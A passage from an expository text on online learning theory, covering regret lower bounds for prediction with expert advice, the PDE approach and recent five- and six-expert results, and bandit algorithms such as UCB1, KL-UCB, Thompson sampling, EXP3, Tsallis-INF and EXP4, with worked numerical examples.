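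This gap comes from the rule itself, so better analysis cannot remove it. Gravin, Peres and Sivan prove in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) that exponential weights with a constant or decreasing learning rate cannot guarantee regret below $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ for any even $N$, and can do only slightly better for odd $N$. Their adversary has two phases, which are easy to follow when the rate $\eta$ is constant.

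1. The adversary splits the experts into two halves and makes the halves lose alternately. After every pair of rounds all experts are level again. In the second round of each pair, however, the learner has just moved probability towards the half that is about to lose. This costs it about $\eta/4$ per pair, or $\eta T/8$ over the game.
2. Near the end, one expert stops losing while all others lose in every round. Until the learner has moved its probability to that expert, it loses about $\ln N/\eta$ more than the expert does.

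Together, the two losses match the upper bound from the previous section for every constant learning rate $\eta$, so tuning $\eta$ cannot improve the bound. Varying the learning rate over time cannot lower the regret below two thirds of that bound.

Better play with few experts therefore requires a different rule. In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) looked for one in a game that ends with probability $\delta$ at each round, and so lasts about $1/\delta$ rounds on average. The expected remaining time is always the same, so the best move depends only on the experts' relative standings, whereas with a fixed horizon it also depends on how many rounds remain.

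Here each expert gains 0 or 1 per round. Gravin and colleagues show that the adversary can give every expert the same expected gain in each round without reducing the regret it can force. All learners then do equally well in expectation, and the regret is the expected difference between the highest total gain and the average one. This difference grows in expectation only in rounds where two or more experts share the lead, because a single leader's total rises at the same expected rate as the average. The adversary therefore tries to make the leader and the runner-up tie as often as possible.

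For two experts, Cover's coin does this. The learner's optimal reply is to follow each expert with the probability that this expert will finish in front. If one leads by $d$, the learner follows the other with probability

$$\tfrac12 \xi^d, \qquad \xi = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-(1-\delta)^2}}{1-\delta} \approx 1-\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and a lead of $d = 5$, this probability is about 0.25. Exponential weights would give the trailing expert probability $1/(1+e^{\eta d})$, and no single $\eta$ makes the two formulas agree for every lead.

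For more experts, Gravin and colleagues proposed the COMB adversary, which ranks the experts by total gain and tosses a coin. On heads all odd-ranked experts gain 1, and on tails all even-ranked ones do, so the gap between neighbours in the ranking always widens or narrows. They computed the regret that COMB inflicts on four experts, and conjectured that COMB is optimal for any number of experts as $\delta$ tends to zero. The conjecture must be limited to small $\delta$ in this way because with four experts the exactly optimal moves already depend on $\delta$ and the size of the gaps as well as on the ranking.

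### A differential equation for the game

Drenska and Kohn (2019), in *Prediction with Expert Advice*, turned the search for optimal play into a problem about a partial differential equation. Let $x_i$ be expert $i$'s total gain minus the learner's, and let $V(x)$ be the expected final regret from position $x$ when both sides play optimally. With probability $\delta$ the game stops and the regret is $\max_i x_i$. Otherwise both sides choose, the position changes by some $\Delta x$, and the game goes on:

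$$V(x) = \delta \max_i x_i + (1-\delta) \min_{\text{learner}}\, \max_{\text{adversary}}\, \mathbb{E}[V(x+\Delta x)].$$

The game lasts about $1/\delta$ rounds, so gaps are typically of size $1/\sqrt\delta$. The function $u(x) = \sqrt\delta\, V(x/\sqrt\delta)$ measures gaps in units of $1/\sqrt\delta$, so each round moves the position by small steps of $\sqrt\delta$.

Suppose the experts marked 1 in a vector $v$ of zeros and ones gain this round, and the learner follows expert $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. To first order, $u$ changes in expectation by $\sqrt\delta \sum_i (\partial u/\partial x_i - \alpha_i)\, v_i$. The partial derivatives are non-negative and add up to 1, because raising every $x_i$ by the same amount raises the regret by that amount. The learner can therefore use them as its probabilities. With $\alpha = \nabla u$ the first-order term vanishes whatever the adversary does,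 and only the second-order term, $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\, v^\top D^2u\, v$, remains. Here $D^2u$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting and letting $\delta$ tend to zero gives

$$u(x) - \tfrac12 \max_{v \in \{0,1\}^N} v^\top D^2u(x)\, v = \max_i x_i .$$

The adversary does best by splitting the experts into two teams for which $u$ curves most sharply and tossing a coin to decide which team gains. Drenska and Kohn prove that the scaled values of the actual game converge to the unique solution of this equation that grows at most linearly. If the experts start tied, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee is $u(0)/\sqrt\delta$ plus lower-order terms.

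For two experts, the solution has the form $u = x_1 + g(s)$, where $s = x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ is the lead. The only useful split puts the experts on opposite teams, and the equation reduces to $g = g''/2$, whose bounded solutions are $g = Ce^{-\sqrt2 s}$. At a tie the learner must treat the experts alike, so $\partial u/\partial x_1 = 1 - \sqrt2\, C = 1/2$, which gives $u(0) = C = \sqrt2/4$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $\tfrac12 e^{-\sqrt2 s}$, which is the limit of the probability $\tfrac12\xi^d$ above.

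For larger $N$, the maximum over splits makes the equation hard to solve. The usual method is to guess a split that is best everywhere, solve the resulting linear equation, and then check that no other split has greater curvature anywhere. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang used this method in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy* (2019) to confirm the COMB conjecture for four experts.

### Five experts

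Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir solved the equation numerically for up to ten experts in *Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice* (2024). Their results suggested that COMB is best everywhere only for up to four experts, that a different split is best for five, and that no single split is best everywhere for six or more.

Mathematicians proved all of this in the autumn of 2026. A split can be written as a string of ones and zeros, ordered from the leader to the last-placed expert, with the same digit for experts on the same team. COMB for five experts is 10101. *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) shows that 10100, which moves only the last-placed expert to the other team, has the greatest curvature at every position. COMB is equally good only where the top two experts are level and the third and fourth are level too.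 *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos, 2026) independently derives an equivalent solution, with the same value at the origin, using a random process that describes the gaps between ranked experts.

*The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) extends the solution to a known number of rounds. The fixed-horizon constant is $2/\sqrt\pi \approx 1.128$ times $u(0)$ for each $N$ up to five. This factor appears because regret grows like the square root of the game's length, and the square root of a random length with mean $1/\delta$ averages about $\tfrac{\sqrt\pi}{2}/\sqrt\delta$. The conversion is exact when the same split is best in both games.

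| Experts | $u(0)$, where regret is $u(0)/\sqrt\delta$ | Optimal regret, known $T$ | Exponential weights, known $T$ | Splits that are best everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\sqrt2/4 \approx 0.354$ | $0.399\sqrt T$ | $0.589\sqrt T$ | 10 |
| 3 | $\sqrt2/3 \approx 0.471$ | $0.532\sqrt T$ | $0.741\sqrt T$ | 101 and 100 |
| 4 | $\pi/(4\sqrt2) \approx 0.555$ | $0.627\sqrt T$ | $0.833\sqrt T$ | 1010 and 1001 |
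| 5 | $45\pi^2/(512\sqrt2) \approx 0.613$ | $0.692\sqrt T$ | $0.897\sqrt T$ | 10100 |

Over 10,000 rounds with five experts, optimal play guarantees a regret of about 69, and exponential weights about 90.

Most of the work in the five-expert proofs is checking that none of the sixteen different splits beats 10100. For the game with random stopping, Calder and Drenska reduce this to 21 inequalities in one variable and prove them with 147 exact polynomial certificates. They also formalized the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version covers both main theorems except the proof that the formula is the unique weak ("viscosity") solution, where they cite an earlier result. The formalization for a known horizon likewise leaves out Drenska and Kohn's theorem connecting the equation to the game. Both papers state that ChatGPT and Claude helped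 develop the proofs and prepare the text, and that the authors take full responsibility for the contents. Bayraktar and colleagues used Mathematica to check lengthy algebra, but readers can verify their written proofs without it.

### Six or more experts

Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that, for both kinds of horizon, no fixed split is best at every position when there are six or more experts. They eliminate the candidate splits step by step.

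Experts who are too far behind to catch up no longer affect the game, so if a split is best everywhere for six experts, its first five digits must be best everywhere for five. The proof shows that 10100 is the only such split for five experts. It then examines how $u$ behaves when one expert is far ahead, and finds that a split that is best everywhere can put at most one other expert on the leader's team. The string 10100 already has one, so every later digit must be 0. This leaves only 101000 for six experts, and 10100 followed by more zeros for larger numbers. To exclude these, the proof considers positions where three experts are level and far ahead of the rest. If the remaining candidate were best everywhere, $u$ would have to curve more sharply at those positions than the equation permits.

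The result also rules out an adversary that picks at random among several fixed splits with constant probabilities. An optimal adversary must use the sizes of the gaps as well as the ranking, and nobody has yet described one. ChatGPT and Claude assisted with this paper too. Its main results have a Lean formalization that assumes known properties of the value functions.

The exact value of $u(0)$ for six experts is unknown, but an earlier lower bound by Kobzar, Kohn and Wang and a new upper bound by Calder and Drenska place it between about 0.615 and 0.706. For very many experts, they show that $u(0)$ approaches $\sqrt{\pi\ln N/8}$, which is the coin-flip constant $\sqrt{\ln N/2}$ divided by $2/\sqrt\pi$. Whether the factor $2/\sqrt\pi$ is exact for any particular $N$ above five is an open question.

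None of these theorems by itself refutes the COMB conjecture, which concerns a game that starts with all experts tied. "Not globally optimal in the equation" means that at some positions another split has greater curvature. A tied start lies in the set where COMB is as good as any split, so COMB could lose nothing if play stayed close to that set. But play can move away from it. If the odd-ranked team of five tied experts gains in the first round, three experts have 1 and two have 0, and the third and fourth are no longer level. One such step is negligible as $\delta$ tends to zero, so a refutation has to show that play is far enough from the set, for enough of the game, that the adversary loses a fixed fraction of its regret. In the November 2026 version of their first five-expert paper, Calder and Drenska announce a proof that COMB is not asymptotically optimal in the actual game with five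 or more experts, but they list the paper containing it as in preparation.

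## Bandit feedback with finitely many arms

With bandit feedback, a learner can judge an arm only by pulling it. If arm $a$ has mean reward $\mu_a$ and gap $\Delta_a$, each pull of it loses $\Delta_a$ in expectation. In the stochastic setting the pseudo-regret is therefore

$$\bar R_T = \sum_a \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_T(a)],$$

where $N_T(a)$ is the number of times the learner pulls arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. To bound the regret, it is enough to count the pulls of inferior arms.

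### UCB1 from a confidence interval

Suppose the seller of the song download keeps the price fixed and tests two cover pictures. One leads to a sale with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, but the seller does not know which is which. A sale counts as a reward of 1, so the gap is 0.1.

A seller who knew the gap $\Delta$ and the horizon could show each cover $m$ times and then keep the one that had sold more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $m$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by $w$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2mw^2}$, and the same holds for falling short. The worse cover can lead after the test only if one of the two averages is off by at least $\Delta/2$, which has probability at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. The regret is then at most

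$$m\Delta + 2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}\,\Delta T .$$

Seldin minimises this by choosing $m = 2\ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta^2$, which gives a bound of $2\ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta + 2/\Delta$. For the two covers and 10,000 customers, this means trying each cover 921 times, with a regret of at most 112.

Real sellers rarely know the gap. With many arms, this plan also has to test every arm long enough to resolve the smallest gap, even though a few pulls would expose the worst arms. UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, avoids both problems and does not need the horizon. After pulling every arm once, the learner pulls the arm with the highest index

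$$U_t(a) = \hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average reward of arm $a$ so far and $N(a)$ is the number of pulls behind that average. The square root is the width of a confidence interval. Putting it into Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability of $t^{-4}$, so the index is very likely to lie above the arm's true mean. An arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, so one rule handles both exploitation and exploration.

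Suppose the learner pulls an inferior arm $a$ in round $t$, at a time when the best arm's index is at least its true mean $\mu^*$ and the average of arm $a$ exceeds its own mean by at most one width. The learner chose $a$ because its index was the highest, so

$$\mu^* \le U_t(a^*) \le U_t(a) \le \mu_a + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}} .$$

Hence $\Delta_a \le 2\sqrt{2\ln t/N(a)}$, which rearranges to

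$$N(a) \le \frac{8\ln t}{\Delta_a^2} .$$

Once the learner has pulled the arm more than $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ times, it can pull it again only if one of the two confidence intervals fails. The number of pulls $N(a)$ itself depends on earlier rewards, so the proof has to allow for every value it could take. There are at most $t$ of these, and each fails with probability at most $t^{-4}$, so an interval fails in round $t$ with probability at most $t^{-3}$. Summed over all rounds and both intervals, this adds fewer than 2.5 pulls, however long the game lasts. The expected number of pulls is thus at most $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ plus a small constant, and since each costs $\Delta_a$, the leading term of the regret is

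$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a} .$$

An arm slightly worse than the best adds more total regret than a clearly bad one, because as the gap between two arms narrows, the number of pulls needed to tell them apart grows faster than the regret per pull shrinks.

For the two covers, the leading term of the guarantee is 737 after 10,000 customers, whereas tossing a coin for each customer has a regret of 500. The guarantee is better than the coin's regret only after about 15,400 customers.

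### The Lai-Robbins lower bound

Much of this weakness comes from the proof and the width of the interval. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins determined how much of the logarithmic term is unavoidable. For rewards of 0 or 1 (Bernoulli rewards), their bound uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac pq + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which measures how much evidence one toss of a coin with bias $p$ provides, on average, against the hypothesis that its bias is $q$. Consider any learner that does reasonably well on every set of Bernoulli arms, in the sense that its expected number of pulls of each inferior arm grows more slowly than $T^c$ for every $c>0$. Then

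$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\bar R_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)} .$$

The condition excludes learners such as one that always shows the first cover, which has zero regret whenever that cover happens to be better.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof for two arms compares the actual problem with one in which the inferior arm is the better one. Suppose cover A sells with probability 0.5 and cover B with probability 0.6, and imagine a second world in which A sells with probability just above 0.6. If the learner shows A only $n$ times, its data are typically about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\,0.6)}$ times as likely in the second world as in the first. When $n$ is below $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6)$ by some fixed percentage, this factor is much larger than $1/T$. A learner that often showed A so few times in the first world would therefore also do so in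 the second with probability well above $1/T$. There it would show the wrong cover in almost all $T$ rounds, and its expected number of mistakes would exceed what the condition allows.

For the two covers, $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6) \approx 0.0204$, so the leading term of the lower bound at $T=10{,}000$ is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.0204}\times 9.21 \approx 45,$$

compared with 737 for UCB1. In terms of pulls, the comparison is about 451 against 7,368. The lower bound is asymptotic, so 45 is not a strict minimum for this particular horizon.

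One factor of 4 between the two numbers comes from the UCB1 proof, which assumes that the inferior arm's average is a full width too high whenever the learner pulls it. Usually the average is close to the mean, and the learner stops pulling the arm once one width, instead of two, is smaller than the gap. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a sharper analysis by Garivier and Cappé along these lines, which lowers the leading term to about 184. The other factor of 4 comes from UCB1's conservative width. With the narrower width $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/(2N)}$ and $\alpha$ just above 1, the leading term approaches $\ln T/(2\Delta)$, or 46 in this example.

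The match is this close only because the probabilities are near one half. If the covers sold with probabilities 0.85 and 0.95, the gap would again be 0.1 but the lower bound would fall to about 13, since rewards near 0 or 1 vary less and reveal differences sooner. UCB1 does not exploit this, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. KL-UCB does. Its index is roughly the largest $q$ for which

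$$N(a)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu(a),q) \le \ln t .$$

At $t=10{,}000$, an arm pulled 100 times with an average reward of 0.5 has a UCB1 index of 0.93 and a KL-UCB index of about 0.71. For Bernoulli rewards, KL-UCB attains the constant in the Lai-Robbins lower bound.

Thompson sampling comes from Thompson's 1933 paper on clinical trials. The learner starts with a uniform prior for each arm's success probability and updates it after every pull. In each round it draws one value from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the largest draw. For example, a cover with 6 sales in 10 showings has a posterior density proportional to $p^6(1-p)^4$. An arm with little data has a wide posterior and sometimes produces the largest draw, so the learner keeps exploring it. Agrawal and Goyal published the first proof of logarithmic regret only in 2012, and Kaufmann and colleagues showed in the same year that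 the rule attains the lower bound for Bernoulli rewards.

With full feedback and random losses, regret need not grow with $T$, as the bound by Mourtada and Gaïffas shows. Under bandit feedback, regret grows logarithmically because the learner has to play an inferior arm to check that it is inferior. Seeing one outcome per round instead of $K$ is not enough on its own to cause this growth. In one of Seldin's exercises, the learner still sees only one arm's reward per round but may look at a different arm from the one it plays, and regret then stops growing.

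In another exercise that isolates this effect, a shop has an established product that sells with known probability 0.5 and a new one that sells with unknown probability. A suitable learner has bounded regret if the new product is better, because selling it also provides the data that confirm its quality, but regret grows logarithmically if the new product is worse.

These results concern average regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the regret of a single run of UCB1 can be of order $T$, with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in $T$. Salomon and Audibert proved that rules that don't use the horizon $T$ can hardly improve on this polynomial rate, whereas a rule that uses $T$ can make large deviations exponentially unlikely.

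### Logarithmic regret and the worst case

For a fixed set of arms, regret grows like $\ln T$, but no learner can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ over all sets of $K$ arms. The two bounds are consistent because the constant in front of $\ln T$ depends on the gaps, which may be arbitrarily small.

With two arms whose means differ by $\Delta$, regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta T$, the regret from pulling the worse arm every time. When the means are near one half, a good rule also keeps regret to roughly $\ln T/(2\Delta)$. Over 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 10 for a gap of 0.001, because the arms are almost equally good, and about 15 for a gap of 0.3, because the learner finds the better arm quickly. The smaller of the two limits is largest, at about 215, when the gap is near 0.021.

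With $K$ arms, a learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of each to detect a gap of $\Delta$, or $K/\Delta^2$ rounds in total. This equals the whole horizon when

$$\Delta = \sqrt{K/T} .$$

At this gap, the game ends just before the learner finds the best arm. The learner has lost about $\Delta$ in most rounds, which adds up to about $\Delta T = \sqrt{KT}$. If the arms stay the same while $T$ increases, the learner finds the best one and its regret grows only logarithmically in $T$. The gap therefore has to shrink as the horizon grows to keep the regret at order $\sqrt{KT}$.

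The lower-bound proof in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi makes this precise. In a base world, every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. In world $i$, arm $i$ does so with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ instead, so its expected reward is $\varepsilon$ higher than that of the other arms.

1. In the base world the $K$ arms share $T$ pulls, so the average arm receives $T/K$.
2. The learner's data differ between the base world and world $i$ only through pulls of arm $i$. Each such pull contributes $\varepsilon\ln\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \approx 2\varepsilon^2$ to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two worlds. Averaged over the arms, the total is about $2\varepsilon^2T/K$.
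3. Pinsker's inequality says that the probability of any event changes by at most the square root of half the divergence. The share of pulls that arm $i$ receives in world $i$ is therefore, on average over $i$, at most about $1/K + \varepsilon\sqrt{T/K}$.
4. All other pulls lose $\varepsilon$ each.

In at least one world, then, the regret is at least about

$$\varepsilon T\left(1-\frac1K-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac TK}\right).$$

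Choosing $\varepsilon$ close to $\tfrac12\sqrt{K/T}$ makes this a constant times $\sqrt{KT}$. The general theorem has the constant $1/20$. For $K=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, the displayed expression gives 64. The factor $K$ enters through the second step. Under full feedback, every round would give evidence about arm $i$, and the divergence would be $2\varepsilon^2T$ instead of $2\varepsilon^2T/K$.

UCB1 comes within a logarithmic factor of this worst case, with regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. A variant, MOSS (Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case), removes the extra factor. Audibert and Bubeck bounded its regret, up to a constant, by the smaller of $\sqrt{KT}$ and $\frac{K}{\Delta}\ln\frac{T\Delta^2}{K}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, so a single nearly optimal arm weakens the second bound for all the others. In 2022 Garivier and colleagues combined MOSS and KL-UCB in a rule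 that attains both the Lai-Robbins constant and the order $\sqrt{KT}$.

### EXP3 and arbitrary losses

These confidence intervals are valid only if the losses come from fixed distributions. UCB1 is also deterministic apart from ties, so an adversary can force linear regret. Randomisation alone does not solve the problem. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, constructed an environment in which Thompson sampling has almost linear regret, even though the differences between the arms' mean losses stay fixed while the overall level of the losses moves up and down.

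Exponential weights can cope with arbitrary losses but need the loss of every arm. EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation), which Auer and colleagues introduced, replaces the missing losses with estimates. If the learner pulls arm $a$ with probability $p_t(a)$, the estimate is

$$\tilde\ell_t(a) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(a)/p_t(a) & \text{if the learner pulled } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

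The learner then runs exponential weights on the totals of these estimates.

Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the arm goes unobserved. Given the past, the expected estimate is

$$p_t(a)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a)} + (1-p_t(a))\cdot 0 = \ell_t(a),$$

so it is unbiased. The first customer from the earlier pricing example, whose limit was 0.80, shows how this works. The prices 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 had losses 0.50, 0.25 and 1, and the seller chose each with probability 1/3.

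| Price posted | Estimate for 0.50 | Estimate for 0.75 | Estimate for 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The estimates in every row are far from the true losses, but averaged over the rows they equal the true losses. If the seller posts 0.75, the best of the three prices for this customer, only that price has a positive estimated loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.26.

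This odd-looking reaction keeps the learner from getting stuck on one arm. Pulling an arm can only worsen its standing, so the learner needs no separate exploration. With rewards instead of losses, pulling an arm would improve its standing, and early luck could keep the learner on a poor arm. The original version of EXP3 used rewards, so it mixed in some uniformly random choices.

Seldin's version of the proof for exponential weights requires only non-negative losses, so it applies to these estimates. For every arm $a$, it gives

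$$\sum_{t}\sum_{b} p_t(b)\tilde\ell_t(b) - \sum_t\tilde\ell_t(a) \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac\eta2\sum_t\sum_b p_t(b)\,\tilde\ell_t(b)^2 .$$

In expectation, the left-hand side is the learner's loss minus that of arm $a$, because the estimates are unbiased. The squares on the right are where bandit feedback costs more. The estimate for arm $b$ equals $\ell_t(b)/p_t(b)$ with probability $p_t(b)$, so its expected square is $\ell_t(b)^2/p_t(b)$. This is huge for an arm that the learner rarely pulls, but the sum weights it by $p_t(b)$, which cancels the denominator:

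$$\sum_b p_t(b)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(b)^2}{p_t(b)} = \sum_b \ell_t(b)^2 \le K .$$

With full feedback the corresponding sum is an average of squared losses and is at most 1. The extra variance of the estimates thus raises the limit from 1 to $K$, and the regret is at most $\ln K/\eta + \eta KT/2$. With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ this becomes

$$\bar R_T \le \sqrt{2KT\ln K} .$$

For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 679, whereas exponential weights with full feedback guarantee about 107. The ratio is $2\sqrt K \approx 6.3$. The factor $\sqrt K$ comes from the variance of the estimates, and the factor 2 arises because the estimates can be as large as $1/p_t(a)$, so the proof does not use Hoeffding's lemma. If the learner does not know the horizon, the learning rate $\sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, or about 960.

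This bound on pseudo-regret is guaranteed to hold for expected regret only if the adversary is oblivious. Individual runs can be much worse, because the rare, very large estimates create high variance. A variant called EXP3.P adds a small bias to the estimates so that they are unlikely to understate the total reward of a good arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that its regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and 99 per cent confidence, this bound is about 4,280, compared with a maximum possible regret of 10,000.

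### Removing the logarithm with Tsallis entropy

EXP3 exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$. The exponential form of the weights causes this excess, and a different formula removes it. Audibert and Bubeck found such a family of rules in 2009. Zimmert and Seldin refined it into Tsallis-INF, named after the Tsallis entropy and the "implicitly normalized forecaster". If $\tilde L(a)$ is the estimated total loss of arm $a$, the learner chooses the probabilities $w$ that minimise

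$$\sum_a w(a)\tilde L(a) - \frac4\eta\sum_a\sqrt{w(a)} .$$

The first term favours arms with small estimated losses, and the second rewards spreading the probability. Exponential weights solve the same kind of problem with Shannon entropy in the second term. Here the solution is

$$w(a) = \frac{4}{\eta^2(\tilde L(a)-x)^2},$$

where the number $x$, which is smaller than every $\tilde L(a)$, makes the probabilities add up to 1. No simple formula gives $x$, but a few steps of Newton's method find it. The probability of an arm that has fallen behind now declines like the inverse square of its deficit, much more slowly than under exponential weights.

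The regret bound depends on how much the second term can favour a spread-out choice over a single arm, and on how strongly the noise in the estimates disturbs the probabilities. For exponential weights these quantities are $\ln K$ and $K$, and the best learning rate gives regret of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. Under Tsallis-INF, a small increase in an arm's estimated loss lowers its probability $w$ at rate $\eta w^{3/2}$, compared with $\eta w$ for exponential weights. Multiplying by the variance of the estimate, which is of order $1/w$, leaves $\sqrt w$ instead of 1 for each arm. Since $\sum_a\sqrt{w(a)}\le\sqrt K$, the noise contributes at most order $\sqrt K$. The entropy term is also of order $\sqrt K$, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt K\cdot\sqrt K}=\sqrt{KT}$.

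Zimmert and Seldin prove that the learning rate $2/\sqrt t$ gives a pseudo-regret of at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ in any adversarial environment, without knowledge of the horizon. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds this is 1,266, more than the bound of 960 for EXP3 with unknown horizon. EXP3's bound has an extra logarithmic factor but a smaller constant, so this version of Zimmert and Seldin's bound is better only for more than about 55 arms. A second version uses lower-variance estimates and has leading term $2\sqrt{KT}$, but its additional terms are large at this horizon. Constants in this area vary widely. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves the same rates with a bound of $32\sqrt{(K-1)T}$, which for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds is 9,600, barely below the trivial bound of 10,000.

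The more surprising property of Tsallis-INF is that its regret is also logarithmic when the losses are random, although the learner does nothing to find out which setting it is in. Let $w_t(a)$ now stand for the expected probability of arm $a$ in round $t$. Apart from smaller terms, the proof bounds the regret by

$$\bar R_T \le \sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{c\sqrt{w_t(a)}}{\sqrt t}$$

for some constant $c$. In the stochastic setting, the regret is also exactly $\sum_t\sum_a\Delta_a w_t(a)$. Writing the regret as twice itself minus itself, and using the upper bound for the first part and the exact expression for the second, gives

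$$\bar R_T \le \sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\left(\frac{2c\sqrt{w_t(a)}}{\sqrt t}-\Delta_a w_t(a)\right) \le \sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{c^2}{\Delta_a t} .$$

The last step replaces each bracket with its maximum over $w_t(a)\ge0$. Since $\sum_t 1/t$ is about $\ln T$, the resulting bound is of order $\sum_a\ln T/\Delta_a$. Intuitively, regret can be large only if inferior arms keep high probabilities for a long time, and the upper bound grows too slowly to allow that.

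The square root in the entropy term is the right power for this purpose. After $t$ rounds, an arm with gap $\Delta$ has fallen behind by about $\Delta t$. With $\eta=2/\sqrt t$, its probability is then about

$$\frac{4}{(4/t)(\Delta t)^2} = \frac{1}{\Delta^2t},$$

which over $T$ rounds adds up to $\ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls, the order that the Lai-Robbins bound requires for means near one half. For other powers, the entropy term would have to include the unknown gaps.

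For the two covers, the logarithmic bound is about 545 after 10,000 customers, slightly below the adversarial bound of 567. After a million customers, the logarithmic bound is about 747 and the adversarial bound is 5,658. With the lower-variance estimates, the leading constant is within a factor of 2 of the Lai-Robbins bound when mean losses are close to one half. In simulations of that case, Zimmert and Seldin found that Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and clearly better than UCB1 and EXP3.

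The proof of logarithmic regret assumes a unique best arm because it can leave only one arm out of the sum. Zimmert and Seldin conjectured, partly based on their experiments, that this condition is unnecessary. The argument also applies when an adversary changes otherwise random losses. If the changes total at most $C$, the additional regret is of order $\sqrt{C\sum_a\ln T/\Delta_a}$.

Earlier methods had also combined stochastic and adversarial guarantees, but less completely. Bubeck and Slivkins let the learner begin as if the losses were random, test this assumption continually, and switch permanently to an adversarial method if the test failed. Their regret bounds had extra logarithmic factors. Tsallis-INF needs no test, but its guarantee covers only pseudo-regret. Auer and Chiang proved that no learner with the optimal stochastic pseudo-regret can also have the optimal high-probability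 regret against an adversary.

### Experts who advise on arms

A learner may want to compete with rules for choosing arms, and there can be far more rules than arms. Suppose the seller has four prices and customers from five countries. A pricing policy assigns one price to each country, so there are $4^5=1{,}024$ policies. Treating each policy as an arm and running EXP3 would give a regret bound of about 11,900 over 10,000 customers, which is useless because it exceeds the number of customers.

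EXP4 (EXP3 with expert advice) treats the policies as experts and the prices as arms. In each round $t$, every expert $h$ recommends a probability distribution $q_t(h,\cdot)$ over the $K$ arms.

1. The learner averages the recommendations using its current weights for the $N$ experts, and draws an arm from the resulting distribution.
2. It observes that arm's loss and forms the same estimates $\tilde\ell_t(a)$ as in EXP3.
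3. It assigns expert $h$ the estimated loss $\sum_a q_t(h,a)\tilde\ell_t(a)$ and updates the experts' weights exponentially.

One observation therefore informs the learner about every expert that gave the chosen arm positive probability. If a French customer refuses a price of 1.00, all 256 policies that charge French customers 1.00 receive the same estimated loss.

The proof follows that of EXP3, with $\ln N$ in place of $\ln K$ because the weights are now on experts. The variance term does not grow with $N$. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an expert's average estimated loss is at most the average of the squares. Averaging over the experts leads back to $\sum_a p_t(a)\tilde\ell_t(a)^2$, whose expectation is at most $K$. The regret relative to the best expert is therefore at most

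$$\sqrt{2KT\ln N} .$$

For the 1,024 policies, this bound is about 745, compared with 186 under full feedback. Running a separate copy of EXP3 for each country gives the same bound, since $\ln N = 5\ln4$. EXP4 also works when the experts lack this structure or when the learner cannot see what their advice depends on.

The bound contains a logarithm because the learner has to search among $N$ experts, and a factor $K$ inside the square root because the learner sees the loss of only one of $K$ arms. Neither factor is specific to EXP4. Seldin reports that Chase and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$ in 2025, and that a 2014 algorithm by Kale matches it.

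### What an additional option costs

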